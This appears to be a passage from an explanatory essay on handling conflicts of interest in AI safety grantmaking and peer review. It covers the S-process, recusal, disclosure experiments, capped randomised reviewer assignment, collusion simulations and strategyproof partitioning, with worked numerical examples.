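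The funder, usually Jaan Tallinn, then does the same for the recommenders, stating how much he values giving each of them another dollar to direct. An algorithm distributes the money in small amounts. For each amount, it picks the recommender whom the funder currently values most, then gives the money to the application where that recommender sees the highest marginal value, given what the application has already received from everyone. The funder can see what an extra million dollars would fund before committing it, and can make final adjustments.

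Because the functions extend beyond the actual budget, the Survival and Flourishing Fund can also simulate larger budgets. According to its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), METR, which tests what AI systems can do, would have received another $220,000 if the budget had been $5 million larger, and another $1.21 million if it had been $15 million larger.

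The S-process favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about. Recommenders who dislike a grant can publicly disendorse it, and the fund marks it with an asterisk but still pays it. The 2026 round also uses the S-process, and recommendations are due in the autumn, according to Granted AI, a website that lists grants.

### A worked case with one recusal

Suppose a funder has $300,000 and values two recommenders, Ines and Omar, equally, so they take turns directing $50,000 at a time, starting with Ines. Three projects have applied, and each can use up to $150,000. The table shows how much each recommender values each project's first, second and third $50,000.

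| Project | Ines | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Lie detector | 10, 8, 6 | 8, 6, 3 |
| Theory group | 7, 5, 3 | 5, 2, 1 |
| Training course | 4, 2, 1 | 10, 7, 4 |

With no conflicts, Ines uses her first two turns to fund the lie detector and her last to fund the theory group. Omar uses all three of his to fund the training course. He also likes the lie detector, but Ines has already funded it by the time he might.

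Now suppose Ines lives with the lie detector's lead researcher. In an earlier round of the real process, recommenders with a conflict could answer questions about an applicant but had to stay out of the discussion and could not fund the applicant. Under that rule, Ines funds the theory group on all three turns. Omar again starts with the training course. On his second turn, he funds the lie detector because its first $50,000 is worth 8 to him and the course's second $50,000 is worth 7. He funds the course again on his last turn.

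| Project | No conflict | Ines recused | Ines recused but strategic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie detector | $100,000 | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| Theory group | $50,000 | $150,000 | $50,000 |
| Training course | $150,000 | $100,000 | $150,000 |

The lie detector survives, but with half the money. On a committee that needed Ines to explain the project, it might have got nothing.

The last column shows a weakness of recusal. Ines can't fund the lie detector, but she can pretend that the training course is her favourite and pay for all of it. Omar then doesn't need to fund the course, so he gives two turns to the lie detector and one to the theory group. Every project ends up with what it would have received without the recusal, even though Ines never entered a number for her housemate's project. Habryka told Chen that recommenders might similarly hold back from projects they expect others to fund,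 which is one reason he wants the funder to go last and check their reasoning. A funder who knew about Ines's housemate would have a better chance of noticing what she had done, so disclosure is still useful after a recusal.

The safeguard also depends on Omar knowing enough about lie detectors to value them. Habryka says the fund wants every recommender to read every application, which he considers a waste of effort, and he would let them specialise. He is probably right about the effort, but if recommenders specialised, a project would be more likely to lose its only informed supporter when that person had a conflict of interest.

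One funding round shows how little outsiders can infer from the results. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares among the six recommenders on the round's Main Track. They are the chief executive and president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had applied. The Main Track recommended $46,000 for MIRI, while the three recommenders on a separate Freedom Track recommended $1,561,000. We would expect these results if Bourgon and Soares were recused and others funded MIRI anyway, but also if the other four Main Track recommenders were unenthusiastic. In 2024, when neither man was among the named recommenders, the Main Track recommended nothing for MIRI.

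### Experiments on disclosure

Disclosure can correct a bias only if the people told about it adjust their judgments by roughly the right amount. John and colleagues (2019) tested whether peer reviewers do this in a randomised trial published in the BMJ. At the journal *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, 838 reviewers assessed 1,480 manuscripts. Half the reviewers, chosen at random, saw the authors' conflict-of-interest declarations before they began. Average ratings were about 2.7 out of 5 in both groups, and there was no clear difference even among papers whose authors had declared a conflict.

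The reviewers may have ignored the declarations, they may not have known how much to mark a paper down for them, or the papers may not have deserved lower marks. The trial is only indirect evidence on the policies above, because it concerned authors' conflicts, whereas a grants panel has to adjust for a colleague's. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that disclosure works by itself.

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) studied a situation closer to the panel's problem. Participants guessed the value of the coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had a better look at the jar. The guessers and some of the advisers earned more when the guess was accurate. Other advisers earned more when it was too high, and the experimenters told only some of the guessers about this conflict.

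Advisers who were paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those with a secret conflict suggested about $20, and those whose conflict was disclosed suggested about $24. The guessers who knew about the conflict did discount the advice, but not by enough to offset the extra exaggeration, so they did worse than those who didn't know about it. Cain and his colleagues proposed that advisers may exaggerate more after disclosure because they expect a discount, or because they feel free to do so once the other person has had fair warning.

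Grantmakers have more reason for restraint than these advisers, because they work with the same colleagues for years and would lose influence if they became known for overselling friends. But when only one panel member understands a proposal, the others are in the same position as the guessers, who couldn't see the jar properly. The case for keeping a reviewer with a conflict is strongest then, and colleagues are also least able to correct for the conflict.

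The example round has the same problem. Suppose A admits that it competes with B but still marks B's proposal down to 4, while E gives it a 7. If the funder counts A's rating at half weight, B's mean is (0.5 × 4 + 7) / 1.5 = 6.0, and A still takes the second grant with 7.0. If the funder ignores A's rating completely, B gets 7.0 and ties with A, but the funder has effectively recused A and lost the only specialist review of B. The funder would do better to ask A for written reasons and have someone else check them. For example, an outside statistician who knows little about the rest of the field could test a claim that B's dataset is contaminated.

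## The case for limiting which reviewers can be matched to which papers

Recusal and disclosure only work if somebody knows about the conflict of interest. When nobody does, organisers can still assign papers so that no reviewer can count on getting a particular one, whatever their reason for wanting it.

### The assignment problem

The usual method of assigning reviewers, which maximises total similarity, was the starting point for Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments*. In symbols, let S(r, p) be the similarity score between reviewer r and paper p, and let M(r, p) be 1 if r reviews p and 0 if not. The software chooses the values of M that

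maximise the sum of S(r, p) × M(r, p) over all reviewers and papers

while giving every paper exactly ℓ reviews and no reviewer more than k papers. M must also be 0 for every pair in the conflict graph.

There are far too many possible assignments to check one by one, but computers can find the best one quickly, even with thousands of papers, because the problem is a linear program, in which the total and the limits are simple sums. Solutions to linear programs often include fractions, such as 0.4 of a reviewer, but this one always has a best solution in whole numbers.

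Maximising the total similarity between reviewers and papers can be unfair to individual papers. If a submission combines cryptography with alignment, the software may send the best cryptographers and the best alignment researchers to papers in only one of those fields, where they add more to the total. Organisers can instead maximise the similarity for the paper whose reviewers match it least well, and Jecmen and colleagues also adapted their method to that goal.

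The method is also predictable. The same scores normally produce the same assignment, so a reviewer who can raise their own score for a paper enough will get to review that paper.

### Where the scores come from

Organisers have had no principled way to decide how much text matching, subject areas and bids should each count towards a similarity score. According to Saveski, Jecmen and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies*, they pick a formula and spot-check a few of the resulting pairs. AAAI, one of the largest general AI conferences, used this one in 2021:

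similarity = (0.5 × text score + 0.5 × subject score)^(1 / bid)

The part in brackets is between 0 and 1, so a higher bid raises the similarity. If the text and subject scores average 0.5, a bid value of 1 leaves the similarity at 0.5, a value of 2 raises it to about 0.71, and a value of ½ lowers it to 0.25.

People can influence all three inputs. The text score depends on which past papers a reviewer lists and on how the authors word their submission. Reviewers and authors choose their own subject areas. Bids are the easiest to change. Xing and Brian (2026) point out in *Looking for Bidding Teammates* that reviewers give up nothing by bidding and that the system cannot check bids against their real interests. Many papers also attract few bids, so a single eager reviewer could stand out. At NeurIPS in 2016, 278 of the 2,425 papers received at most two positive bids.

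Organisers can make bids count for less. Suppose they rank reviewers by a weighted average of text score and bid. One reviewer competing for a paper has a text score of 0.7 and a lukewarm bid of 0.5, and another has a text score of 0.6 and the highest possible bid of 1. The eager reviewer leads by 0.80 to 0.60 if text and bids count equally, but the lukewarm reviewer leads by 0.68 to 0.64 if text counts for 90%. Reducing the weight on bids helps against a reviewer who bids strategically, but not against a close rival, whose text score will be high anyway.

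### Capping the probability of a match

Jecmen and colleagues wanted to prevent reviewers from arranging to get a friend's paper and praising it, and from "torpedo reviewing", in which a reviewer seeks out a paper they dislike to get it rejected. They cite a warning that two or three people among hundreds of reviewers could bid for every paper in a controversial new line of research and keep it out of print. A young alignment agenda with a few committed critics would be vulnerable to this.

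One solution is to make the assignment partly random. The programme chairs cap the probability that any reviewer will be assigned a particular paper.

First, it solves the linear program again, with M(r, p) now a probability between 0 and q. The solution is a table of probabilities with the highest expected similarity possible under the cap q.

The algorithm then turns the table of probabilities into an actual assignment. Suppose two reviewers each have a ½ chance of getting each of two papers. The algorithm gives one paper to each reviewer, choosing at random who gets which. Each reviewer still has one paper and each paper one reviewer, and every pair had the ½ chance that the table specified. The algorithm keeps shifting probability between entries in this way until every entry is 0 or 1.

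The cap holds however much a reviewer manipulates their bids or profile, and whatever their motive. Most earlier work on strategic reviewing assumed that reviewers wanted to get their own papers accepted, but a cap also limits a reviewer who has a grudge, a friend among the authors or a rival theory. However, it keeps honest specialists away from papers just as often.

Using data reconstructed from ICLR 2018, Jecmen and colleagues found that a 50% cap kept 90.8% of the highest possible total similarity. OpenReview has offered the method since 2021, and AAAI used it in 2022 and 2023.

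The cap doesn't have to be the same for every pair. Chairs could set it to 0 for current colleagues, 0.2 for people who last wrote a paper together four years ago, and 0.5 for everyone else. This would make the change in how a pair is treated less sudden than it is under conference rules when a three-year limit expires. But the chairs would have little evidence for choosing the numbers, and they would still need to know which people had written papers together.

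Randomness also protects reviewers' anonymity. If a conference published its similarity scores and its algorithm, authors could normally work out who had reviewed their papers. If the chance of any match were capped at 50%, those data alone could never make them more than 50% sure of a reviewer's identity. A conference could therefore let outsiders check its scores for signs of favouritism without exposing its reviewers.

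### The cap in the example round

In the example round, topic partners normally supply one of each proposal's two reviews, and the total similarity is 7.8. With q = ½, a partner can supply only half a review on average, so outsiders supply the other one and a half. Each proposal's expected similarity is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 1.5 × 0.4 = 1.05, and the total for all six is 6.3, or about 81% of 7.8.

The simplest way to do this is to toss one coin for the whole round. On heads, the funder uses the best assignment, which has a similarity of 7.8. On tails, it bars all the partners from reviewing each other, which gives 4.8. A therefore reviews B's proposal half the time, and the funder loses half as much similarity on average as it would by always barring partners.

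This protects B better than it protects the round as a whole. A comes third with honest ratings, so it can win a grant by marking down either B or C. It has a ½ chance of being assigned B's proposal. If it isn't, it reviews two of the other four, and if the draw treats those four alike, it has a ½ chance of being assigned C's. A therefore still has a ½ + ½ × ½ = ¾ chance of being able to win a grant by cheating. The cap works best when a reviewer wants to help or harm one particular paper. When everyone is competing for the same two grants, it only makes opportunities to cheat less certain.

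The size of the field also limits how low the cap can go. Each proposal in the example round needs two reviews from five possible reviewers, so at least one of them must have a 2/5 or greater chance of being assigned to it. In the invented field of 30 specialists, where about seven people were free to review a proposal, three reviews per proposal would require a cap of at least 3/7, or about 43%. A conference with hundreds of suitable reviewers per paper could choose a much lower cap, although lowering it would reduce the similarity between papers and their assigned reviewers.

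### Reciprocal reviews and reviewers from the same place

In the best assignment for the example round, A and B review each other, as do C and D, and E and F. Suppose A and B agree to give each other 10s, and that both of A's reviewers would honestly have given it a 7. A's mean rises to (10 + 7) / 2 = 8.5, and so does B's, because E still gives B a 7. A and B win both grants, and C, the best proposal, gets nothing with a mean of 8.0.

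A ban on reciprocal reviews prevents this exchange. Only one partner in each pair can review the other, so the best total is 3 × 0.9 + 9 × 0.4 = 6.3, the same as with the cap. If A reviews B, giving B a 10 doesn't help A, and B would have won a grant anyway. If B reviews A, giving A a 10 puts A ahead of B, and B loses its grant. B would do this only if A could repay the favour elsewhere, such as in next year's round.

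Here the funder can use both safeguards and lose no more than it would with one. It tosses a coin for each pair to decide which partner reviews the other, then arranges the outside reviews so that none are reciprocal. Each partner then has a ½ chance of reviewing the other, and the total is still 6.3. In a larger round, the losses from the two safeguards might add up, but they would probably overlap.

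*CABAL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) says that AAAI banned reciprocal reviews and began auditing the remaining cases after it reported signs of coordinated bidding for its 2027 conference. Three people can evade such a ban by each reviewing the next person's paper in a circle. Organisers can ban longer circles too, but this makes reviewers an even worse match for their papers, and a group with one more member than the longest banned circle can still evade the rule.

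Another rule limits which reviewers can judge a paper together, because two dishonest reviewers out of three can outvote the honest one. Jecmen and colleagues considered capping the chance that two particular people get the same paper. With arbitrary caps for every pair, the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. But they found an efficient method for a simpler rule, which puts reviewers into groups by institution or region and allows at most one from each group on a paper. In their tests, adding this rule to the 50% cap barely reduced the quality of the matches any further.

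Kuznetsov, Afzal and colleagues (2024) write in *What Can Natural Language Processing Do for Peer Review?* that conferences already try to give each paper a diverse set of reviewers. A firm rule requiring this would stop two employees of the same AI company from forming a majority of the reviewers on a paper about that company's models. But if the rule grouped reviewers by region, it could exclude many good ones, because the field is concentrated in a few cities.

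### Two models of collusive bidding

Two papers from September 2026 study reviewers who agree to bid on each other's submissions and rate them highly. Conferences do not release the necessary records, so both papers rely on simulations.

Xing and Brian were interested in strangers who recruit each other in online groups to trade favourable reviews. At first sight, such deals should fail. Once I am assigned your paper, writing a dishonest review takes effort and might get me punished. My reward depends on your review of my paper, so I would do better to accept your favour and review your paper honestly. You can work this out too, so neither of us should make the deal.

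The deal can last if the two expect to meet again at later conferences. In Xing and Brian's model, this requires

δ ≥ (d × π + e) / b + c / (ρ × b)

Here δ is how much a colluder values the next conference relative to this one, including the chance that the partnership survives until then. The benefit of receiving an inflated review is b. Writing one takes effort e and leads to a punishment π with probability d. A colluder loses c by using up a bid on the partner's paper, and the bid leads to an assignment with probability ρ.

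A cap lowers ρ, which makes the condition harder to meet, but the direct effect is small. Xing and Brian assume that c is 2% of b. In their simulation, a cap of 0.35 reduced ρ from 0.673 to 0.311 for colluders who combined several kinds of manipulation. With these values, the last term rises only from about 0.03 to 0.06.

They argue that the cap does more damage to collusion by stopping colluders from checking up on each other. If I am colluding and my partner doesn't get my paper, I can't tell whether they bid and were unlucky or never bid. I could end the partnership after a certain number of misses in a row, but too low a limit would make me drop an honest partner, and too high a limit would let my partner stop bidding and still collect my favours. Without the cap, any limit from three to five misses works in the model. With the cap, no limit works, because I would need to allow at least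 seven misses to keep the risk of wrongly dropping an honest partner below 10%, but any limit over five would let a cheat get away with it.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that δ is 0.85. If δ were 0.90, the same formulas would allow up to eight misses, and the partnership could survive the cap. The result also matters less for AI safety, where people who trade favours may well be friends or colleagues. They could ask each other, and they have other reasons to keep their word.

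The simulated conference had 6,000 papers, 9,000 reviewers and a 25% acceptance rate. Two people who made a simple deal each raised their chance of acceptance from 25.0% to 28.2%. When 5% of reviewers colluded using the combined strategy, they displaced 70 papers by honest researchers, out of about 1,500 acceptances. An organiser who looked only at the average quality of accepted papers would not notice, because it hardly changed: the papers that got in through collusion and the ones they displaced were close to the borderline.

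| Safeguard | Collusive bids that succeeded, combined strategy | Similarity kept for honest reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 100% |
| Ban on reciprocal reviews | 66.5% | 100.0% |
| Cap of 0.35 | 31.1% | 96.8% |
| Both | 30.8% | 96.8% |

The ban did little even against simple pairs, whose success rate fell from 31.2% to 25.7%. If each partner has a 31% chance of getting the other's paper, both succeed only about 10% of the time, and when they do, the ban cancels only one of the two reviews. The cap may appear to do little harm because the simulation had 9,000 reviewers, which left plenty of substitutes for anyone the cap turned away. Xing and Brian also had to assume values for the benefit of an inflated review and the punishment for writing one, and they put more weight on the direction of their results than on the exact numbers.

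Zhou and colleagues simulated a much smaller conference, with 100 synthetic papers and 140 reviewers based on the profiles of real researchers. A language model played every reviewer, so the team could run the same conference with honest reviewers and then with either 20% or 50% of the reviewers who had submitted papers colluding in groups of two or three.

When the reviewers were honest, 28% to 30% of the targeted papers got a reviewer from the group by chance. Collusion raised this to between 72% and 77%. Colluders then rated those papers about two points higher, on a ten-point scale, than the honest reviewers of the same papers did. Even when half the authors colluded, the average rating across the whole conference rose only from 4.34 to 4.72, and the reviewers' top 30 papers overlapped with an independent grader's top 30 about as much as without collusion.

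The success rate was high in large part because of how the simulated conference counted bids. It scored each pair of reviewer and paper as text similarity plus twice the bid, where bids went up in steps of one. Text similarity runs roughly from 0 to 1, so raising a bid by one step outweighed any difference in expertise. A conference that gave bids less weight would presumably be harder to manipulate. Zhou and colleagues did not test this or any other safeguard, and language models may not rate papers as people do.

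In one simulation, a method for detecting colluding reviewers from their bids found 16 of the 18 colluders, but only by flagging 89 of the 140 reviewers. It also flagged 17 of the same 18 people when they were bidding honestly, because they worked on similar topics and naturally wanted to read each other's papers. AI safety is a small field, and researchers with a shared agenda would look equally suspicious. That is a good reason to limit every reviewer's chance of being assigned a given paper in advance, instead of trying to identify cheats from their bids.

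### Estimating what other assignments would have produced

Random assignment also lets organisers compare policies with little extra work. An experiment in which two groups of reviewers judge the same papers under different rules would require many extra reviews. But Saveski and colleagues realised that a conference with a cap has already run a kind of experiment, because chance decided some of its assignments.

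Their method reweights the reviews that the conference received. Each review counts in proportion to

probability of that pair under the other policy / probability under the policy actually used

Suppose the funder in the example round used the cap and wants to know whether its reviewers would have been more expert without it. Under the cap, a topic partner has a 1/2 chance of reviewing a proposal and each outsider has a 3/8 chance. Without it, the partner always reviews, and each outsider has a 1/4 chance if the funder picks one at random. Dividing the chance without the cap by the chance under it gives partner reviews a weight of 1 ÷ (1/2) = 2 and outside reviews a weight of (1/4) ÷ (3/8) = 2/3.

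Suppose the draw produced three reviews by partners, who rated their own expertise 9 out of 10, and nine by outside reviewers, who rated theirs 6. The average rating is 6.75. Without the cap, the estimated average would be (3 × 9 × 2 + 9 × 6 × 2/3) / 12 = 7.5. If the funder had barred partners, the weights would be 0 and 4/3, and the estimate would be 6.0. The funder can therefore compare all three policies after running only the capped one.

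The method cannot directly assess a pair that had no chance of being assigned, because the weight would require dividing by zero. For these pairs, Saveski and colleagues calculated a range of possible values. They assumed, among other things, that a reviewer whose bid, text score and subject score all equal or exceed another reviewer's would write a review at least as good.

Saveski, Jecmen and colleagues applied the method to a 2021 workshop on differential privacy, with 95 papers, 35 reviewers and a cap of 0.5, and to AAAI 2022, with 8,450 papers, 3,145 reviewers and a cap of 0.52. Their shorter account of the study, *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer Review Assignment Strategies in Computer Science*, reports that the cap reduced quality marginally at the workshop and slightly more at AAAI. The workshop result is encouraging for AI safety because 35 reviewers is about the size of a specialist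 community.

At the workshop, review quality was also higher when text similarity counted for 80% of the score and bids for 20% than when they counted equally. The organisers could have reduced the influence of bids and got better-matched reviewers. At AAAI, the study instead compared text similarity with subject areas, and changing their relative weights made little difference.

"Quality" in this study meant reviewers' self-reported expertise and confidence. A rival who wanted to get a paper rejected might score highly on both. The study is therefore good evidence that a cap reduces expertise only slightly, but it did not measure how much bias the cap removed. Organisers could investigate that by applying the same weights to the ratings, for example to estimate how much average ratings would change if former co-authors never reviewed each other.

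### Letting reviewers volunteer

A journal has no fixed pool of reviewers, so it can look for more. The Alignment Journal, for example, lets researchers nominate themselves. Its tentative plans, published before its launch, also let people nominate other researchers. Editors would judge the nominees' expertise as they would anyone else's. The plans cite the precedent of SciPost Physics, which lists all its papers under review and invites any researcher to send a report.

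Authors could suggest reviewers too, but editors would typically invite at most one of them. If a paper had three reviewers, an author's friend could then be in the majority only if at least one of the other two sided with the friend.

According to the plans, volunteers may be biased, but the problem is probably much smaller than with reviewers whom authors suggest. That seems right about favouritism, because authors will rarely suggest someone who dislikes their work. But volunteering also gives a hostile rival a chance to become a reviewer. A volunteer has in effect made the highest possible bid, and an editor, unlike a conference with a cap, may simply accept the best-qualified volunteer.

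If enough qualified people volunteer, the editor could draw lots. With nine volunteers for three places, each would have a one-in-three chance, which is lower than the caps used at AAAI and the privacy workshop. But an organised group could still win most of the places by volunteering together. If five of the nine belonged to the same group, they would win at least two of the three places about 60% of the time. Editors could prevent this by inviting only one volunteer per paper, as with reviewers whom authors suggest.

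## The case for separating reviewers from the proposals they compete with

A cap on matches makes cheating less reliable, but A can still win a grant in the example round by marking down a better proposal. A funder can instead make the round strategyproof, which means that changing A's ratings alone never changes A's own chance of a grant. An applicant who cares only about winning then has no reason to mark down rivals, so the funder can keep using applicants as reviewers.

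However, strategyproofness gives reviewers no incentive to review carefully. If A's ratings can't affect A's own application, A does just as well by giving B's proposal a 6 without opening it as by reading it closely.

The usual way to make a round strategyproof is to partition the applicants into groups so that nobody rates a proposal competing with their own for the same places.

### Partitioning the example round

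Suppose the funder puts A, C and E in one group and B, D and F in the other, and gives each group one grant. Everyone reviews two proposals from the other group. Topic partners are in different groups, so they can still review each other, and the total similarity stays at 7.8. With honest ratings, C wins the first group's grant and B wins the second's, as before. If A gives B a 4, B's mean falls to 5.5 and D wins that grant with 6.0, but A still loses to C and so gains nothing.

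The result is worse if the groups are A, D, E and B, C, F. The similarity is again 7.8, but B and C now compete for one grant. C wins it with 8.0, and A wins the other with 7.0. B gets nothing despite its mean of 7.5. The funder would have had the same two winners if A had successfully cheated in the original round.

The funder can divide the six applicants into two groups of three in four ways that separate every pair of topic partners. B and C share a group in two of them, so if the funder picks one of the four at random, B has a ½ chance of losing its grant to A. If A is the only applicant who might cheat, the partition therefore helps only if A was more likely than not to cheat.

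### Why strategyproof selection needs chance

*Sum of Us* (Alon, Fischer and colleagues, 2009) studies a simpler version of the problem. Each member of a group votes for as many of the others as they like, and a rule must choose exactly k members, ideally those with the most votes. Each member cares only about being chosen.

Alon and colleagues proved that when a group chooses some of its own members by vote, any strategyproof rule that uses no randomness will sometimes choose only people with no votes when somebody else has some. This is true even if the rule leaves out just one person.

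The proof is short for three people, X, Y and Z, and two places. When nobody votes, the rule must leave someone out, say Z. Now consider the four cases in which X and Y each either vote for Z or don't, and nobody casts any other vote. In three of them Z has the only votes, so a sensible rule must choose Z. X's vote can't affect whether the rule chooses X, so if it chooses X in one case, it also chooses X in the case that differs only in X's vote. The rule therefore chooses X in an even number of cases, and the same is true of Y. Adding Z's three cases gives an odd total, but filling two places in each of the four cases takes eight selections. So no rule that fills both places can always choose the only person with votes and also prevent people's votes from affecting their own selection.

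The theorem assumes that anyone may vote for anyone, but a funder can fix groups in advance and assign every review across them, so that no proposal has all its support inside its own group. The funder might still put the best proposals in the same group, and applicants might suspect it of choosing the groups to help a favourite. Alon and colleagues also found a rule that doesn't rely on chance and avoids the worst failure by sometimes leaving places unfilled. A funder could do this by saving the unspent money for its next round.

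Their main solution was to draw the groups at random, ignore votes within a group, and take roughly equal numbers of winners from each group. With two groups, the winners have on average at least a quarter of the votes that the best possible choice would have. The rule ignores half the votes, on average, because the voter and candidate are in the same group. It can lose up to half of the remaining votes when the strongest candidates are in the same group and that group has too few places for them.

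The winners' guaranteed share of the best possible total approaches 100% as the number of places, k, grows, if the number of groups also grows at roughly the cube root of k. For 60 grants, that is about four groups. The guarantee is weaker in small rounds. Alon and colleagues showed that no strategyproof rule can guarantee more than half the best total when there is one place, or more than five-sixths when there are two.

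### Letting the ratings set the quotas

If a funder tried to save B's grant by reading the ratings first and then choosing groups of equal strength, A's ratings would affect which group A joined, and the process would no longer be strategyproof. *Strategyproof Peer Selection using Randomization, Partitioning, and Apportionment* (Aziz, Lev and colleagues, 2016) presents a safer method, Exact Dollar Partition, which fixes the groups first and then uses the ratings to set how many places each group gets.

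Each reviewer divides one whole point among the proposals they review, all of which are in other groups, so reviewers can't change the number of points their own group receives. A group's quota is its share of all the points, multiplied by the number of places.

In one of Aziz and colleagues' examples, 18 applicants in three groups of six compete for six places. The outside reviewers think four of the best six are in the first group and two are in the second. Fixed quotas would take two from each group, even though the third received no points. Exact Dollar Partition gives four places to the first group, two to the second and none to the third, and chooses the best six.

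Quotas usually include fractions. In another example, four groups compete for five places and earn quotas of about 1.22, 1.22, 1.02 and 1.55. Each group gets one place, and a lottery decides who gets the fifth, with the last group having about a 55% chance. Aziz and colleagues proved that rounding without a lottery can't both stay strategyproof and always fill the exact number of places. To stay strategyproof, the number of places a group gets may depend only on its own quota, because its members can influence how the other groups' points are divided. A group with a quota of 1.5 must therefore always get one place or always get two. If there are at least three groups, the rule must round 1.5 in the same direction for at least two of them. When both have that quota and the others have whole numbers, the funder ends up with one place too many or too few.

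This method would do little for the example round. With two equal groups, each gives all its points to the other, so each always gets one place. With three groups of two, B and C, the two best proposals, could both win only if the other four applicants gave them more than three of their four points. If each of those four reviewed one of the pair and one weaker proposal, and split their point in proportion to ratings of 8 and 6, B and C's group would have a quota of about 0.76 places. The lottery would then give neither of them a place about a quarter of the time.

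Separating reviewers from competing proposals works better in larger rounds. Aziz and colleagues simulated rounds of 130 proposals, modelled on a trial by the US National Science Foundation. Their method chose between 0.5% and 5% more of the top proposals than fixed quotas did, and its results varied less. It gave about one of 30 places, and two at worst, to a weaker proposal than would have been funded by taking the highest scores from honest reviewers. But the simulation assumed that all reviewers shared the same underlying ranking and departed from it only by random error. AI safety researchers disagree about which agendas are promising, so the simulation may overstate how well all the methods work.

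### Conferences with many authors and papers

Each applicant in the example round has one proposal. At a conference, a reviewer may have several papers, and a paper may have several authors, any of whom may be reviewing. *On Strategyproof Conference Peer Review* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) extended the partition to this setting with the conflict graph.

One method divides reviewers and papers into two groups so that no reviewer has a conflict of interest with a paper in the other group. Each group's reviewers then judge the other group's papers. If every paper needs three reviews and nobody reviews more than six papers, each group can have at most two papers for every reviewer in the other. When these conditions hold, reviewers cannot change the position of their own papers or any others with which they have a recorded conflict. If the recorded conflicts include those with recent co-authors,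 a reviewer cannot help a co-author by marking down competing papers.

Since nobody reads papers from both groups, the organisers get two separate rankings and must merge them without knowing which group is stronger. This does little damage in a large conference. If the organisers split about 900 papers evenly at random and both rankings were perfect, a paper near the middle would typically land about 15 places from its true position.

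Xu and colleagues also asked how closely a final ranking can follow the reviewers' opinions. Their method satisfies a condition called group unanimity. Suppose the papers can be split into two sets so that everyone who read papers from both preferred those in the first. The final ranking must then place a paper from the first set above one from the second whenever at least one reviewer compared the two.

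A stricter condition, pairwise unanimity, requires the ranking to put one paper above another whenever everyone who read both preferred it. They proved that this is generally impossible, even without requiring strategyproofness. For example, one reviewer may prefer paper P to Q, a second Q to R, and a third R to P. If nobody else read both papers in any of these pairs, no ranking can satisfy all three preferences.

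When every reviewer reads every paper, this problem disappears, and a simple points system can achieve pairwise unanimity. But Xu and colleagues proved that no system with pairwise unanimity can also be strategyproof in this setting, even in the weak sense that each reviewer has at least one paper whose position they cannot change. They also suspect that group unanimity and strategyproofness are incompatible whenever shared reviewers link all the papers, as they do at most conferences, but they proved this only for a simple arrangement with three reviewers.

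### When everyone is connected

Suppose A and B have recently written a paper together, as have B and C, C and D, D and E, and E and F. If the funder counts co-authorship as a conflict of interest, A must be in the same group as B, B in the same group as C, and so on. This puts all six applicants in one group with nobody to review them, so no valid partition exists, even though each applicant has at most two co-authors in the round.

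The funder could split the applicants between C and D anyway and bar co-authors from reviewing each other. Nobody could affect their own grant, but C could help D by marking down E and F.

Xu and colleagues propose excusing the best-connected authors from reviewing while still letting them submit papers. If the funder excuses C and D, the chain splits into two groups. A and B can review D, E and F, while E and F review A, B and C. This is strategyproof, but each remaining reviewer has three proposals instead of two, and no proposal gets a review from its topic partner. The total similarity falls from 7.8 to 4.8. Even if the less expert reviewers give the same means as before, the winners are C, with 8.0, and D, with 6.0. A and B both have higher means than D but lose because they are in C's group.

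Real conferences have proved easier to divide. Xu and colleagues counted 489 papers by 1,417 authors at ICLR 2017 and treated all the authors as possible reviewers, because the real reviewers' names were secret. The papers fell into 253 separate pieces. The largest contained 133 papers, or 27%, so the papers could still be divided into two groups of similar size. Keeping so many papers together could exclude the reviewers who knew them best, so Xu and colleagues tried removing the authors with the most papers from the reviewer pool.

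| Authors excused from reviewing | Papers in the largest piece | Authors in the largest piece |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 133 | 371 |
| 20 | 74 | 205 |
| 50 | 18 | 55 |
| 100 | 8 | 28 |

Excusing 50 people from reviewing, or 3.5% of the authors, shrank the largest connected group by 86%. A conference that size could easily spare them, but in AI safety, the researchers with the most papers may include many of the reviewers the organisers most want.

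The ICLR figures also count only authorship of the submitted papers. NeurIPS and ICML treat shared employers and past collaboration as conflicts too, and each extra link makes a partition harder. In the invented field of 30 specialists, each has ties to eight others, so any separate group with no ties to the rest must contain at least nine people. If the ties fall at random, there is almost certainly no such group. Splitting the specialists at random into two groups of 15 would leave about 62 of their 120 ties between the groups, too many to remove by excusing a few people.

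Organisers could recruit reviewers who have not submitted anything. Xu and colleagues left open how much a few such reviewers would help. For AI safety, this would again mean recruiting from adjacent fields, or asking specialists not to apply for funding in the rounds they review.

### The cost in expertise

Dividing people into two groups halves the pool of reviewers for each paper. In data from ICLR 2018, which had 911 papers, Xu and colleagues found that this lowered the average similarity between papers and their assigned reviewers from 0.0880 to 0.0782, or about 11%. A random split into equal halves lowered similarity by about as much, so keeping co-authors together added almost nothing to the loss. Halving the pool would probably reduce similarity more at a workshop with 35 reviewers, because a paper that loses its best reviewer has fewer substitutes.

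In *Strategyproofing Peer Assessment via Partitioning*, Dhull, Jecmen and colleagues (2022) looked for splits that preserve more expertise. They first studied rounds in which everyone submits one proposal and gives and receives the same number of reviews. A random split into two groups keeps, on average, at least half the best possible similarity between reviewers and proposals, because each well-matched reviewer and proposal have about a 50% chance of landing in different groups.

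A cleverer split can do better, but some loss may be unavoidable. Suppose each proposal needs one review, and A is the only expert on B's proposal, B on C's and C on A's. With only two groups, at least two of the three must share one, so at least one proposal loses its expert. If everyone reviews k proposals, no method of choosing the two groups can guarantee more than (k + 1) / (2k + 1) of the best similarity. This limit is two-thirds for one review each, three-fifths for two and four-sevenths for three.

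One of Dhull and colleagues' methods, called cycle-breaking, starts from the best assignment with one review each. It then puts the people in each loop of who reviews whom into alternate groups. Only loops with an odd number of people lose a match, and they lose their weakest one. The example round kept its full 7.8 because its best matches form three loops of two. Another method, colouring, gives the best possible worst-case guarantee for any number of reviews, as long as the groups are equal.

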